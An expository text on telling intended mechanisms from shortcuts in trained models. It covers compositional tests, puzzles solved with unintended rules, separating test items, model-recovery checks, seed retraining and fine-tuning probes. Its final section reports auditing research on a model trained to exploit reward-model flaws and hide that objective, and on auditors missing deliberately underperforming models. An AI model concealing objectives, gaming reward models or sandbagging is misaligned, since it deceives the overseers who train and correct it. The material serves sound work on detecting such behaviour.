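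Shape, color and action each had two values, giving eight combinations. In the Translate world, the models trained on four of them: red squares, blue squares and red crosses moving up, and red squares moving left. The "distance 0" test used new images of these four combinations. The "distance 1" test used the three combinations that differed from the nearest training combination in one respect, such as blue squares moving left. The "distance 2" test used the last combination, blue crosses moving left, which differed in two respects. Size and position varied at random throughout, and an output counted as correct only if every pixel was right.

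Dimitriadis and Samothrakis compared six architectures of similar size. Three were standard: a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network and a transformer. A fourth, OCL, was designed to separate images into objects. They built the other two, which generate an image by copying pixels from the input. The axial pointer network (APN) chooses a source for each output pixel separately. The axial pointer linear network (APLN) can only rearrange whole rows and whole columns, which suits sideways and upward movement but not rotation.

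All the architectures did well on distance 0 except OCL, which got about three quarters of the images right. In the Translate world, the APLN scored 100% on both distance 1 and distance 2. The APN leveled off at about 80% and did slightly worse at distance 2 than at distance 1. The transformer managed about 40% at distance 1, the convolutional network and the perceptron at most 10%, and OCL 1.3%. None of these four produced any correct images at distance 2. When the convolutional network made errors at distance 1, it nearly always drew the right object but moved it in the direction that kind of object had moved in training. In the Rotate world, no architecture generalized meaningfully, although both pointer networks solved part of the distance 1 test.

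The copying layer makes it possible to see where each output pixel came from. In the APLN, whole rows and columns moved together, carrying the background with them. To measure this, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis compared the displacement p that a network gave each pixel with an ideal displacement p*, and scaled the result by the distance from a random shuffle:

M = mean ‖p* − p‖² / mean ‖p_rand − p‖²

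A value of 0 means perfect agreement with the ideal, in which object pixels move as instructed and background pixels stay in place. The networks mostly moved the object pixels correctly, but the background value was usually about 0.5. A hand-written program that finds the object and moves only that scored 0 for the background. The researchers concluded that the APLN had succeeded because of its built-in bias and had not learned reusable parts.

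The background criterion is too strict as a test of composition. All the background pixels on the canvas are black, so copying one from its own position or from six pixels away gives the same image, and the task provides no reason to prefer either. The APLN's architecture also prevents it from meeting the criterion. It can move an object left only by moving entire columns, including the black pixels above and below the object, so its background value will be above 0 whatever it has learned. The measure also covers only the final layer, and a network could represent objects separately in an earlier one. In one ordinary sense the APLN does recombine parts, since it moved blue crosses left after training in which only red squares had moved left.

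The criterion makes more sense if the claim is that a network has a concept of an object that it can move independently of its surroundings. A patterned background that should stay in place would then distinguish the two mechanisms, because moving whole columns would also move the pattern. The Translate images contain no such patterns.

The comparison between the two worlds better supports the researchers' broader point. The same architecture reached 100% where its row-and-column constraint fitted the task and failed where it didn't. The APN's lower score on Translate is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems, because matching the networks' total size left the APN with a much smaller final processing layer, which reduced its accuracy. On Rotate, though, the APN was only marginally ahead at distance 1 after both pointer networks were enlarged to about 80 million parameters. The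 perfect score is therefore mainly evidence that this design suits this task, and gives a developer little reason to expect success on another.

### Two solutions inside one network

A network may have more than one mechanism, though the discussion so far has assumed only one. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained small transformers from scratch on sentences like those in COGS. The two tasks were translating the sentences from English to Japanese and writing their meaning in logical notation. In training, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". In one of the two tests, they modified indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat".

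The full networks scored almost 100% in-distribution, but on the new sentences they scored 47% in translation and 55% in the notation task. Kumon and Yanaka then searched for subnetworks, parts of the trained network that work when the remaining weights are switched off. In both tasks, they found subnetworks that scored 91% on the new sentences.

To find out how these subnetworks worked, Kumon and Yanaka erased grammatical information from the internal activations and measured the loss in accuracy. Erasing all information about which words form a phrase reduced accuracy almost to zero, so the subnetworks did depend on grammar. A compositional solution should also fail without the information that a phrase modifies an indirect object, but accuracy fell much less when they erased only that. They infer that some of the correct answers came from a second, non-compositional solution. In translation,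 the accuracy that remained after this narrower erasure stopped changing after about 200 of the 500 rounds of training, while the intact subnetwork kept improving. The non-compositional solution therefore seems to have formed early, and the one that uses grammar developed more gradually alongside it.

The inference has two weak points. Kumon and Yanaka selected the weights to keep by training on part of the generalization set, so the 91% is a score on a kind of sentence already used in part of the procedure. They also did not identify the steps the solution uses, so "non-compositional" means only that the solution survived the erasure. They did check that the erasure was not simply damaging the network, and found that translating individual words, which needs no grammar, became only slightly less accurate.

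Adding training sentences in which relative clauses modified indirect objects improved the full network's accuracy on the new sentences by about 40%, and nearly all of the improvement depended on the specific grammatical information. The same kind of test score can therefore come from different mixtures of solutions, depending on what else was in the training data.

### Puzzles solved with unintended rules

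Large language models can state a rule along with their answer, so evaluators can check both. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a collection built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. The researchers gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as text, with the digits 0 to 9 standing for colors, and asked for both the new grid and the rule. They judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or one that didn't fit.

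One puzzle shows a row of colors, coded as digits, and asks for the one in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent digits, sort them and return the second smallest. The rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer on the test grid. For the row 1, 4, 7, it correctly gives 4, but it would also give 4 for the row 4, 1, 7, where the middle color is 1.

The table gives accuracy when the models could also run Python code, and the share of correct grids that came with each kind of faulty or unclear rule. The human figures come from an earlier study in which people saw the puzzles as images.

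| Solver | Correct grids | Unintended rule | Rule that didn't fit | Rule missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Humans | 73.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini, 19% of Claude's and 7% of the humans' came with a rule other than the intended one. Excluding the unclassified rules raises the human figure to about 9%. The gap is probably real, but the missing data leave some doubt. If every unclassified human rule had been unintended, the human rate would be 26%, close to that of o3. The models also saw digits where the humans saw colors, and people given digits might have found numerical patterns too. Beger and colleagues note that nobody has tested this.

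A model's stated rule is only indirect evidence of its mechanism. The model's grid matched its stated rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, so the rules do describe the answers. But when they ran each model three times on 48 test grids, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, although the overall rates hardly changed. The overall rates therefore describe how often a model produces unintended rules, not a fixed method it uses for a given puzzle.

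When the puzzles were given as images instead of text, accuracy understated, rather than overstated, how often o3 identified the intended rule. It produced the correct grid for only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often stated the rule correctly and then produced the wrong grid.

Beger and colleagues also tested a later model, GPT-5.2, on ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 after replacing the ten digits that encode colors with symbols such as "?" and "&". Because the color codes are arbitrary, this change should not affect a solver that uses the intended ideas. Accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. The drop could come from numerical shortcuts or from greater difficulty reading grids in an unfamiliar format, and the accuracy figures alone cannot distinguish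 these explanations. Most of the model's correct answers survived the change, so whatever produced them did not depend on the digits.

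## Choosing test items on which rival mechanisms disagree

A tester can often avoid an ambiguous result, such as GPT-5.2's drop in accuracy on puzzles with symbols in place of digits, by working out in advance what each candidate mechanism would answer on each item. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the rival mechanisms that could produce right answers on the held-out test.
2. Compute the share of held-out items that each rival would solve.
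3. Add separating items, which a rival would get wrong.
4. Check, using simulated models whose mechanism is known, that the finished test would pick out the right one.

One way to find rival mechanisms is to look for simpler rules that fit the training data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* gives two examples. In one, a model must accept strings that consist of some zeros followed by the same number of ones, and it trains on every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a list of those two strings fits the data perfectly. The string 000111 distinguishes the two mechanisms because it follows the intended rule but isn't on the list. In the other example, the model must decide whether two marked points lie on exactly opposite sides of a ring. All the negative training cases put the points on separate rings, so checking whether the points are connected always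 gives the right answer in training. A single ring with the two points side by side distinguishes these rules because the points are connected but not opposite.

### How much a pass should change the odds

The value of a pass depends on how likely it was under each mechanism. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | intended) / P(result | rival).

Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to use the intended rule or a particular shortcut. Suppose also that a model using the intended rule would pass an ordinary held-out test 95% of the time, and a model using the shortcut would pass 90% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds in favor of the intended rule by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the tester's confidence in that rule from 50% to about 51%.

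Now the tester adds a separating test, which a model using the intended rule passes 95% of the time and a model using the shortcut passes 5% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the model uses the intended rule by 19 and raises the tester's confidence in that to about 95%. A failure would lower it to about 5%.

Matching this one pass would take 55 passes on ordinary tests if the results were independent given the mechanism. They usually are not, because a shortcut that passed one batch of ordinary items will probably pass the next. Each further pass therefore adds less evidence than the first.

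A test that separates rival mechanisms can also be too hard to be useful. If a model using the intended rule passes 10% of the time and one using the shortcut passes 5% of the time, a pass doubles the odds that the model uses the intended rule, but a failure hardly changes them.

### Measuring what each rival would solve

In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a test several mechanisms could solve. They trained small transformers on sequences of up to 200 facts such as "dc = c", meaning d combined with c gives c. Each letter stands for an element of a group, a set in which any two elements combine to give another, as the hours on a clock do under addition. What each letter stands for changes between sequences, so the model must answer the final query from the earlier facts.

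Suppose the query is "dp =". Todd and colleagues considered five algorithms that might answer it:

- Verbatim copying finds "dp = p" earlier in the sequence and repeats the answer.
- Commutative copying finds the reversed fact, "pd = p", and uses its answer.
- Identity recognition infers from "dc = c" that d leaves every element unchanged, so the answer must be p.
- Closure-based cancellation collects the letters that belong to the same group and crosses out the answers to other facts that have d on the left or p on the right. In a group, two such facts cannot share an answer.
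- Associative composition chains several facts together, using the rule that (xy)z = x(yz).

If a sequence contains both "dp = p" and "dc = c", a correct answer could come from either copying or identity recognition. To see how common such overlaps were, Todd and colleagues wrote a program for each algorithm and ran the programs in a fixed order on 2,000 random sequences. They credited each algorithm only with sequences that the earlier ones had not solved, and called the share credited to each algorithm its coverage. They then repeated the measurement on 2,000 sequences that contained neither the queried fact nor its reverse, which rules out both kinds of copying.

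They also built five targeted sets of sequences, one for each algorithm, containing the facts that algorithm needs. Every set except the one for verbatim copying left out exact duplicates of the query, and the last three also left out its reverse. The table's coverage figures are averages over sequences of different lengths, and its last column gives the model's accuracy on 400 targeted sequences of 50 facts.

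| Algorithm | Coverage, random sequences | Coverage, no copying possible | Model's accuracy on targeted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 67.9% | – | 100.0% |
| Commutative copying | 12.1% | – | 98.0% |
| Identity recognition | 4.2% | 28.7% | 99.0% |
| Closure-based cancellation | 2.7% | 39.1% | 97.0% |
| Associative composition | 3.6% | 16.9% | 60.2% |
| All five | 90.4% | 84.7% | |
| Model's overall accuracy | 92.4% | 87.3% | |

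A model that could only copy would solve 80% of the random sequences, so a high score on them is little evidence that a model does more than copy. Without the copyable facts, such a model could only guess. Testers can sometimes redesign the data so that a rival mechanism fails on nearly every item, as the permutations did for the chains of relations.

On the sequences without copying, the five algorithms together cover 84.7% and the model gets 87.3% right, so the algorithms leave at least 2.6 points of the model's accuracy unexplained. The unexplained part is larger if the model misses sequences that the algorithms cover, because for each one it misses, it must solve one more that none of them cover to reach 87.3%. The targeted sets suggest that it does miss some, since it solved only about 60% of the sequences built for associative composition.

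The targeted sets also showed differences between architectures that the ordinary held-out score did not. A four-layer model and an eight-layer model both scored 99.4% on held-out sequences, but on associative sequences the four-layer model scored 85.9% and the eight-layer model scored 51.6%.

A high score on a targeted set is harder to interpret than a low one, since a different algorithm may solve the same sequences. Todd and colleagues got better evidence for cancellation from quasigroups. Each element appears exactly once in every row and column of a quasigroup's combination table, as in a solved sudoku, so cancellation still works even though there may be no identity element and the operation may not be associative. Without copying, the model got at most half of the quasigroup queries right. On those where cancellation leaves a single answer, it reached 100% accuracy with about 50 facts.

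### Planting a shortcut and then breaking it

Todd and colleagues had to guess which algorithms their model might use. An experimenter can instead plant a known shortcut in the training data and check whether a separating test detects it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* reports six experiments of this kind, including the one with even and odd positions described earlier. The task was to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One model wrote out and read the whole calculation as a single text, while the recursive model had access only to its current subproblem.

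In one experiment, every training expression had the form

add(square(square(Z)), Y),

where Z is itself an expression with some value z. The researchers chose Y as the last digit of z − z⁴, which makes the final answer equal to z. For example, if z is 3, then z⁴ is 81, which leaves 1. Y is 2, and the answer is 1 + 2 = 3. A model that reads the whole calculation can therefore skip the last steps and copy z. For the test, the researchers drew a new Y. If Y is now 6, the right answer is 7, and a model that copies z still answers 3.

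The table gives results for all six experiments. Each used 300 expressions from the training distribution and 300 with the link broken. The shortcut rate is the share of broken-link expressions on which the whole-text model gave exactly the answer the shortcut predicts.

| Planted signal | Whole-text model, link intact | Whole-text model, link broken | Shortcut rate | Recursive model, link broken |
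|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an inner expression | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Hidden intermediate number | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Sum of the first three inner results | 100.0% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Sum of the last three inner results | 100.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Total based on values and positions of inner results | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Even or odd position of the answer | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

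The low accuracies alone would show only that the whole-text model had not learned the intended calculation. The shortcut rates show what it had learned instead. When the answer is one of ten digits, a random wrong answer would match the shortcut about one time in nine, far less often than any of these rates. The even-or-odd experiment has only two possible answers, so every error matches the shortcut. The evidence there is that accuracy fell to 9.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Testers can apply the same method to natural data by recording which wrong answer each rival mechanism would produce, as well as whether the model was right. When the rivals are motives, the items that separate them can be beliefs, such as a belief that the grader and the users want different things.

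To make the test fair, the researchers discarded designs in which the recursive model's training examples did not determine the intended rule, since the model could then fail for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. They also discarded designs in which the model could infer the planted signal from what it did see. Squaring twice prevents this in the example above, because the last digit of z⁴ seldom reveals z. The fourth powers of 1, 3, 7 and 9 all end in 1, and those of 2, 4, 6 and 8 all end in 6.

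### Combinations that are new only in form

In compositional tests, testers commonly assume that any combination missing from the training data will separate rival mechanisms. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that this assumption can fail when two combinations do the same thing. They call two sequences of functions equivalent over a set of inputs if both give the same output for every input in the set.

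Their functions included "filter", which keeps only the vowels of a string, and "mode", which returns its most frequent letter and breaks ties alphabetically. The two functions reduce "banana" to "a" in either order. For "puzzle", filtering first gives "ue" and then "e", whereas taking the mode first gives "z", which the filter removes. A model that has learned filter-then-mode as a single operation can therefore answer mode-then-filter correctly on many strings without combining the two functions.

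To isolate the effect, Pruthi and colleagues trained models on sequences of six functions and varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in the training data. The models gave the final output without intermediate steps. Their accuracy rose from about 0% when no test sequence had an equivalent to about 80% when all did.

A second set of functions showed the contrast more clearly. Each function replaced every letter with another using a random one-to-one table, so no two of the tested sequences did the same thing. Models that did well on new strings with the sequences they had trained on got 0% on unseen sequences, even those with only two functions. When the researchers added a function that does nothing, accuracy on unseen sequences became nearly perfect. Moving that function within a sequence makes the sequence look new without changing its result.

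Removing only near-duplicates from the test is not enough, because partial agreement can make many apparently new items familiar. Pruthi and colleagues compared each pair of sequences on 1,000 random strings and grouped those that agreed often enough to count as equivalent. With the threshold set at 95% agreement, a split with supposedly no equivalents still gave 84% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 4% when the threshold was lowered to 1%.

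A test can also be unfair to the model. Pruthi and colleagues use "module coverage" for how well the training data cover the positions and neighbors that each function has in the test. They measure the mismatch in positions by

D = (1/k) Σ P_test(i, j) · log( P_test(i, j) / P_train(i, j) ),

where k is the number of positions, P(i, j) is the share of sequences with function i in position j, and the sum runs over all functions and positions. D is 0 if the shares are the same in training and testing. It grows without limit as a function that the test uses in some position becomes rarer there in training. Accuracy fell steadily as D rose, including for models trained to write out every intermediate result.

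Each combination in a good compositional test should therefore compute something that no training combination computes, even approximately. Otherwise, a model that reuses whole operations can pass too easily. The parts of each combination should also appear in positions and next to neighbors that the training data cover. If they don't, failures are hard to interpret, because even a model that combines functions correctly in familiar positions may fail.

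The two conditions can conflict. The equivalent sequences in these experiments often ended with the same functions, so holding out whole groups of them may also leave gaps in training coverage. Such gaps could explain some of the drop in the six-function experiment. They are a less likely explanation for the letter-replacement result, because a random split was enough to bring accuracy to 0% in that experiment.

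Checking intermediate steps gives further evidence for distinguishing rival mechanisms. Models that wrote out their steps on the string functions often reached the right final answer through wrong intermediate results. Final answers and full solutions were right equally often on the letter replacements, where no equivalences exist.

Pruthi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger model, Llama3-8B, which they trained to predict the output of programs from a coding benchmark with several solutions to each problem. Training on some solutions to a problem substantially improved the model's accuracy on the others, but its accuracy on problems with no solutions in the training data hardly improved. Giving the functions random names did not change this pattern. The programs differed in many ways that the researchers could not control, so they do not attribute the whole gain to the solutions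 being equivalent.

### Checking that the test can find the right answer

Even if a test includes items on which the candidate mechanisms disagree, it may fail to identify the right mechanism when those items are few or the answers are noisy. A model-recovery check measures how often the test would succeed. The tester generates answers from each candidate mechanism in turn, analyzes them as if their source were unknown, and counts how often the tester identifies the correct mechanism.

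Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, applied this check to a common method in cognitive science. Researchers often compare neural networks by how well they predict human behavior and treat the best predictor as the best model of human perception. The human data here were 4.5 million judgments in which people saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. To predict the judgments, the researchers turned each network's internal description of the photographs into similarity scores s. A network's probability of picking photograph a from a, b and c is

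exp(s_bc/T) / ( exp(s_ab/T) + exp(s_ac/T) + exp(s_bc/T) ).

Photograph a is the likely choice if b and c are similar. The temperature T sets how random the choices are. Before computing the scores, the researchers fitted a large matrix of weights that mixes the features of the network's description to match the human judgments as closely as possible. With this flexible fitting, several quite different networks came close to the best accuracy possible given how much people disagree, and none was significantly better than all the others.

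Avitan and Golan then took 20 vision networks fitted to the human data and set T so that the simulated answers varied as much as people's do. They picked one network as the source, had it answer new random triplets, and fitted all 20 networks to those answers from scratch. If the method works, the source should predict held-out answers best. They repeated this with each network as the source, using 30 random samples per source, for a total of 600 simulations for each amount of data.

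The analysis identified the source network less than 20% of the time with a few thousand triplets, less than 50% with 100,000, and less than 80% with 4.2 million. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The errors were systematic, and the analysis often named OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 when another network was the source. For four of the 20 networks, an average of more than one competitor predicted the network's answers better than the network itself did.

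The flexible fitting was largely responsible for the difficulty of telling the networks apart. Networks whose descriptions changed most during fitting were harder to recover, because the fitted weights had removed much of what distinguished them. Giving all the networks the same number of adjustable weights did not help. Less flexible fitting made the source easier to identify but lowered accuracy on the human data, so a researcher who chooses a fitting method only for its predictive accuracy will choose the one that is worst at distinguishing the networks. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing images on which the candidate networks disagree, which may help more than collecting additional random triplets.

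The exact percentages apply to these networks and this task, but a tester can run the same check on any list of mechanisms that can be simulated. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a test has 1,000 items and that the intended rule and a shortcut give different answers on only five. Models with either mechanism also get wrong 2% of the items they should get right. The intended rule leads to about 20 errors and the shortcut to about 25, but chance alone typically shifts the count by four or five. A tester who goes by the total score will identify the right mechanism only about 70% of the time, while one who checks which mechanism matches most of the model's answers on the five separating items will almost never be wrong. The tester can learn this from the simulation before testing a real model.

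### Rivals that nobody listed

This procedure's main weakness is that it compares only the mechanisms on the list. In a simulation, the true source of the data is always one of the candidates. Avitan and Golan point out that this is not true of real human data, because none of the networks is the human visual system. Passing a recovery check is therefore necessary for a trustworthy comparison but not sufficient.

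Unlisted mechanisms may also account for some of the results above. The five algorithms that Todd and colleagues listed leave at least 2 points of their model's accuracy on random sequences unexplained, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some mechanisms. When the planted signal was the sum of the last three inner results, the whole-text model gave the right answer 1.0% of the time and the shortcut's answer 79.7% of the time. The other 19% or so of its answers matched neither, and could be errors in adding up the signal or the result of some further rule.

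Suppose the tester in the earlier calculation had instead started with 45% on the intended rule, 45% on the shortcut and 10% on a mechanism nobody had thought of, which passes both tests as often as the intended rule does. After both passes, the shortcut falls to about 4%, the unlisted mechanism rises to about 17%, and the intended rule rises to about 79% instead of 95%. The intended rule is still 4.5 times as likely as the unlisted mechanism, just as it was before the tests. More items of the same two kinds would not change that ratio, because both mechanisms pass them equally often.

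## Searching for failures and retraining the model

Developers can look for signs of unlisted mechanisms without examining the network's internals. They can retrain the model, train it a little further on a new task, or search for inputs on which it misbehaves.

### Retraining with other random seeds

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the reason for retraining with a simulated epidemic that has only two unknown numbers: the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. If S people out of N are still susceptible and I are infected, then

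dI/dt = β · I · S/N − I/D.

At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.35 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.25 per day, but infections peak at about 15% of the population in the first case and 36% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted β and D to early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

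Retraining a large neural network with different random seeds often finds several equally good solutions, though nobody can list them all. D'Amour and colleagues checked that the retrained copies had nearly equal held-out scores. They then used stress tests, which probe behavior the held-out test doesn't cover, to see whether the copies differed by more than chance and whether held-out scores predicted the differences.

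In the vision experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, which all started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the final stage of training. The table gives the average accuracy across copies, with the standard deviation in brackets, in percentage points.

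| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photos | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much in accuracy on pixelated photos as on ordinary ones, and their accuracy on ordinary photos did little to predict which copies would do well on pixelated ones. They varied much less when only the brightness changed. So training had fixed some aspects of the models' behavior but left others to chance.

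D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset). On one task, deciding which noun a pronoun refers to, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. A stress test then measured how strongly each model's tendency to link "she" or "he" to a profession correlated with the share of women who work in it. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of models, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to one trained model, and that claims about an architecture or training method require testing models trained with several seeds.

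These experiments date from 2020, and researchers have since found the same sensitivity in new settings, such as Kohli and colleagues' models for chains of relations.

Agreement between copies is weaker evidence than disagreement because the copies can all learn the same wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues' coin-collecting agents did so consistently across seeds. A developer may also train too few copies. If one run in ten produces a bad model, the chance of seeing no bad model is 59% with five runs and about 0.5% with 50. Fifty runs are expensive for a large model. Varying only the last stage of training costs less but explores fewer of the possible solutions.

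### Further training as a probe

It takes less work to keep the trained model and test how it learns something new from a few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when many fit the data. If a model predicts planetary orbits by using masses, distances and velocities, as Newton's theory does, it should easily learn another quantity that depends on them, such as the gravitational force.

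Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model saw the planets' positions at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. On held-out systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. Its squared error in predicting one step ahead was about 1/6,000 that of a baseline that repeats the last position.

They then fine-tuned the model to output the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points and had the model predict the rest, which it did poorly. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they applied symbolic regression to the predicted force magnitudes. This method searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, in this case using the two masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r. The true law is

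F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

Vafa and colleagues ran symbolic regression on five samples of 1,000 predictions and got five different formulas, none of them correct. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For comparison, they used an "oracle" that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar labeled cases. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions recovered Newton's law all five times.

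All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model, which computes a single function. Vafa and colleagues describe the model as behaving as if it built a different law for each sample, but the different formulas more directly show that the search found no short formula that describes this function well.

The general form of the probe doesn't require a formula. Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on the moves of Othello, a board game in which different orders of moves can lead to the same position. Nearly all of the models' top predictions were legal moves (99.9% for the transformer). The researchers gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on 100 labeled move sequences, and looked at its predictions for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and computed two scores:

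- respecting state = P(same prediction | same board)
- distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

They rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a model that gives every sequence the same label respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish states. The table compares pretrained models with networks of the same design that were only fine-tuned.

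| Architecture | Respecting: not pretrained | Respecting: pretrained | Distinguishing: not pretrained | Distinguishing: pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

None of the pretrained models came close to 1 on both scores. They seemed to group boards by which moves were legal. The transformer's distinguishing score was 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. Predicting legal moves requires only this coarser information, so grouping boards this way is a plausible alternative to tracking the whole board.

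### Whether fine-tuning creates what it seems to reveal

Fine-tuning changes the model, so a bad result may come from the fine-tuning rather than from what the model learned before it. For example, the orbit model might use Newtonian quantities to predict positions, but a small amount of fine-tuning might fail to connect those quantities to the new output.

The oracle shows that the data contain enough information for a learner given the right quantities, but not that a transformer that already represents those quantities would learn to use them. The model-recovery check described earlier would address this by fine-tuning a network known to compute orbits using Newton's laws and testing whether the probe detects this.

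The comparison with the oracle is also uneven. The force depends on both masses, but a light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the positions don't reveal it. The oracle received the masses, while the transformer had to infer the planet's mass from two labeled points in each test system. This problem affects two other results less. In the test on our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence was 1, which cancels the planet's mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion around their common center does reveal the masses. Symbolic regression then gave F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which is also wrong.

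In Othello, the networks without pretraining show how much of a score fine-tuning alone can produce. The transformer respected state about equally well with and without pretraining, so its score of 0.703 is weak evidence of what it learned from the game. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. As the number of examples rose from 10 to 500, the pretrained transformer's score for respecting state fell from 0.862 to 0.578, and its score for distinguishing state rose from 0.363 to 0.853. The number of training steps mattered much less for this model, at least between 50 and 500.

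Fine-tuning is less likely to explain the grouping by legal moves, because the labels were random and so contained no information about legal moves. But boards with the same legal moves may also come from similar move sequences. Vafa and colleagues also report this comparison only for pretrained models.

Other results suggest that pretraining gave the models more knowledge of the board than the low scores imply. When fine-tuned to say which color had more tiles, the pretrained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% without pretraining. Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores do better on such tasks, citing correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 between accuracy and a ratio that combines the two scores. They report only the sizes of these correlations. Correlations calculated from the published scores have the same sizes but are negative, so models with higher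 ratios did worse.

Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without fine-tuning. They gave each model a planet's coordinates at 450 points in time and the force magnitude at ten of them, then asked for the missing magnitudes without saying that they measured force. Most of the predictions were poor, which shows that the difficulty can arise without any change to a model's weights. The results can't show what the orbit transformer had learned, because these were general-purpose models from 2025.

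A success on this kind of probe would be easier to interpret than a failure. If a pretrained model learned the force law from a few examples and an identical network without pretraining could not, the pretraining must have supplied something useful. A failure could mean that the model lacks the right quantities or that the fine-tuning didn't make use of them.

### Searching for inputs that expose a hidden objective

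An auditor can try a scenario, read the response, guess what the model is doing, and choose the next scenario to test that guess, rather than deciding on all the test items in advance. Automated auditors are language models that do the same, often in hundreds of conversations at once. Besides chatting with the model, they can write the first words of its answer, or make it generate the user's side of a conversation, where it may reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant.

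To test whether auditors can detect a hidden objective, researchers need a model whose objective they know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%.

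Fresh copies of an AI agent can repeat the exercise, unlike people who already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine the network's internals. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time and often fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and examining the internals were key to the agents' successes. This may not hold for human auditors, since the agents also had trouble that people wouldn't have, such as keeping track of a long investigation. Anthropic had also used the same exercise while developing the agents, so they may succeed less often on a new case.

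*Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* later recreated the model from publicly available parts, and Anthropic says that the copy resists attempts to expose its hidden behavior through conversation alone. Auditors without access to a model's internals can miss other hidden behavior too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an exercise in which such auditors failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

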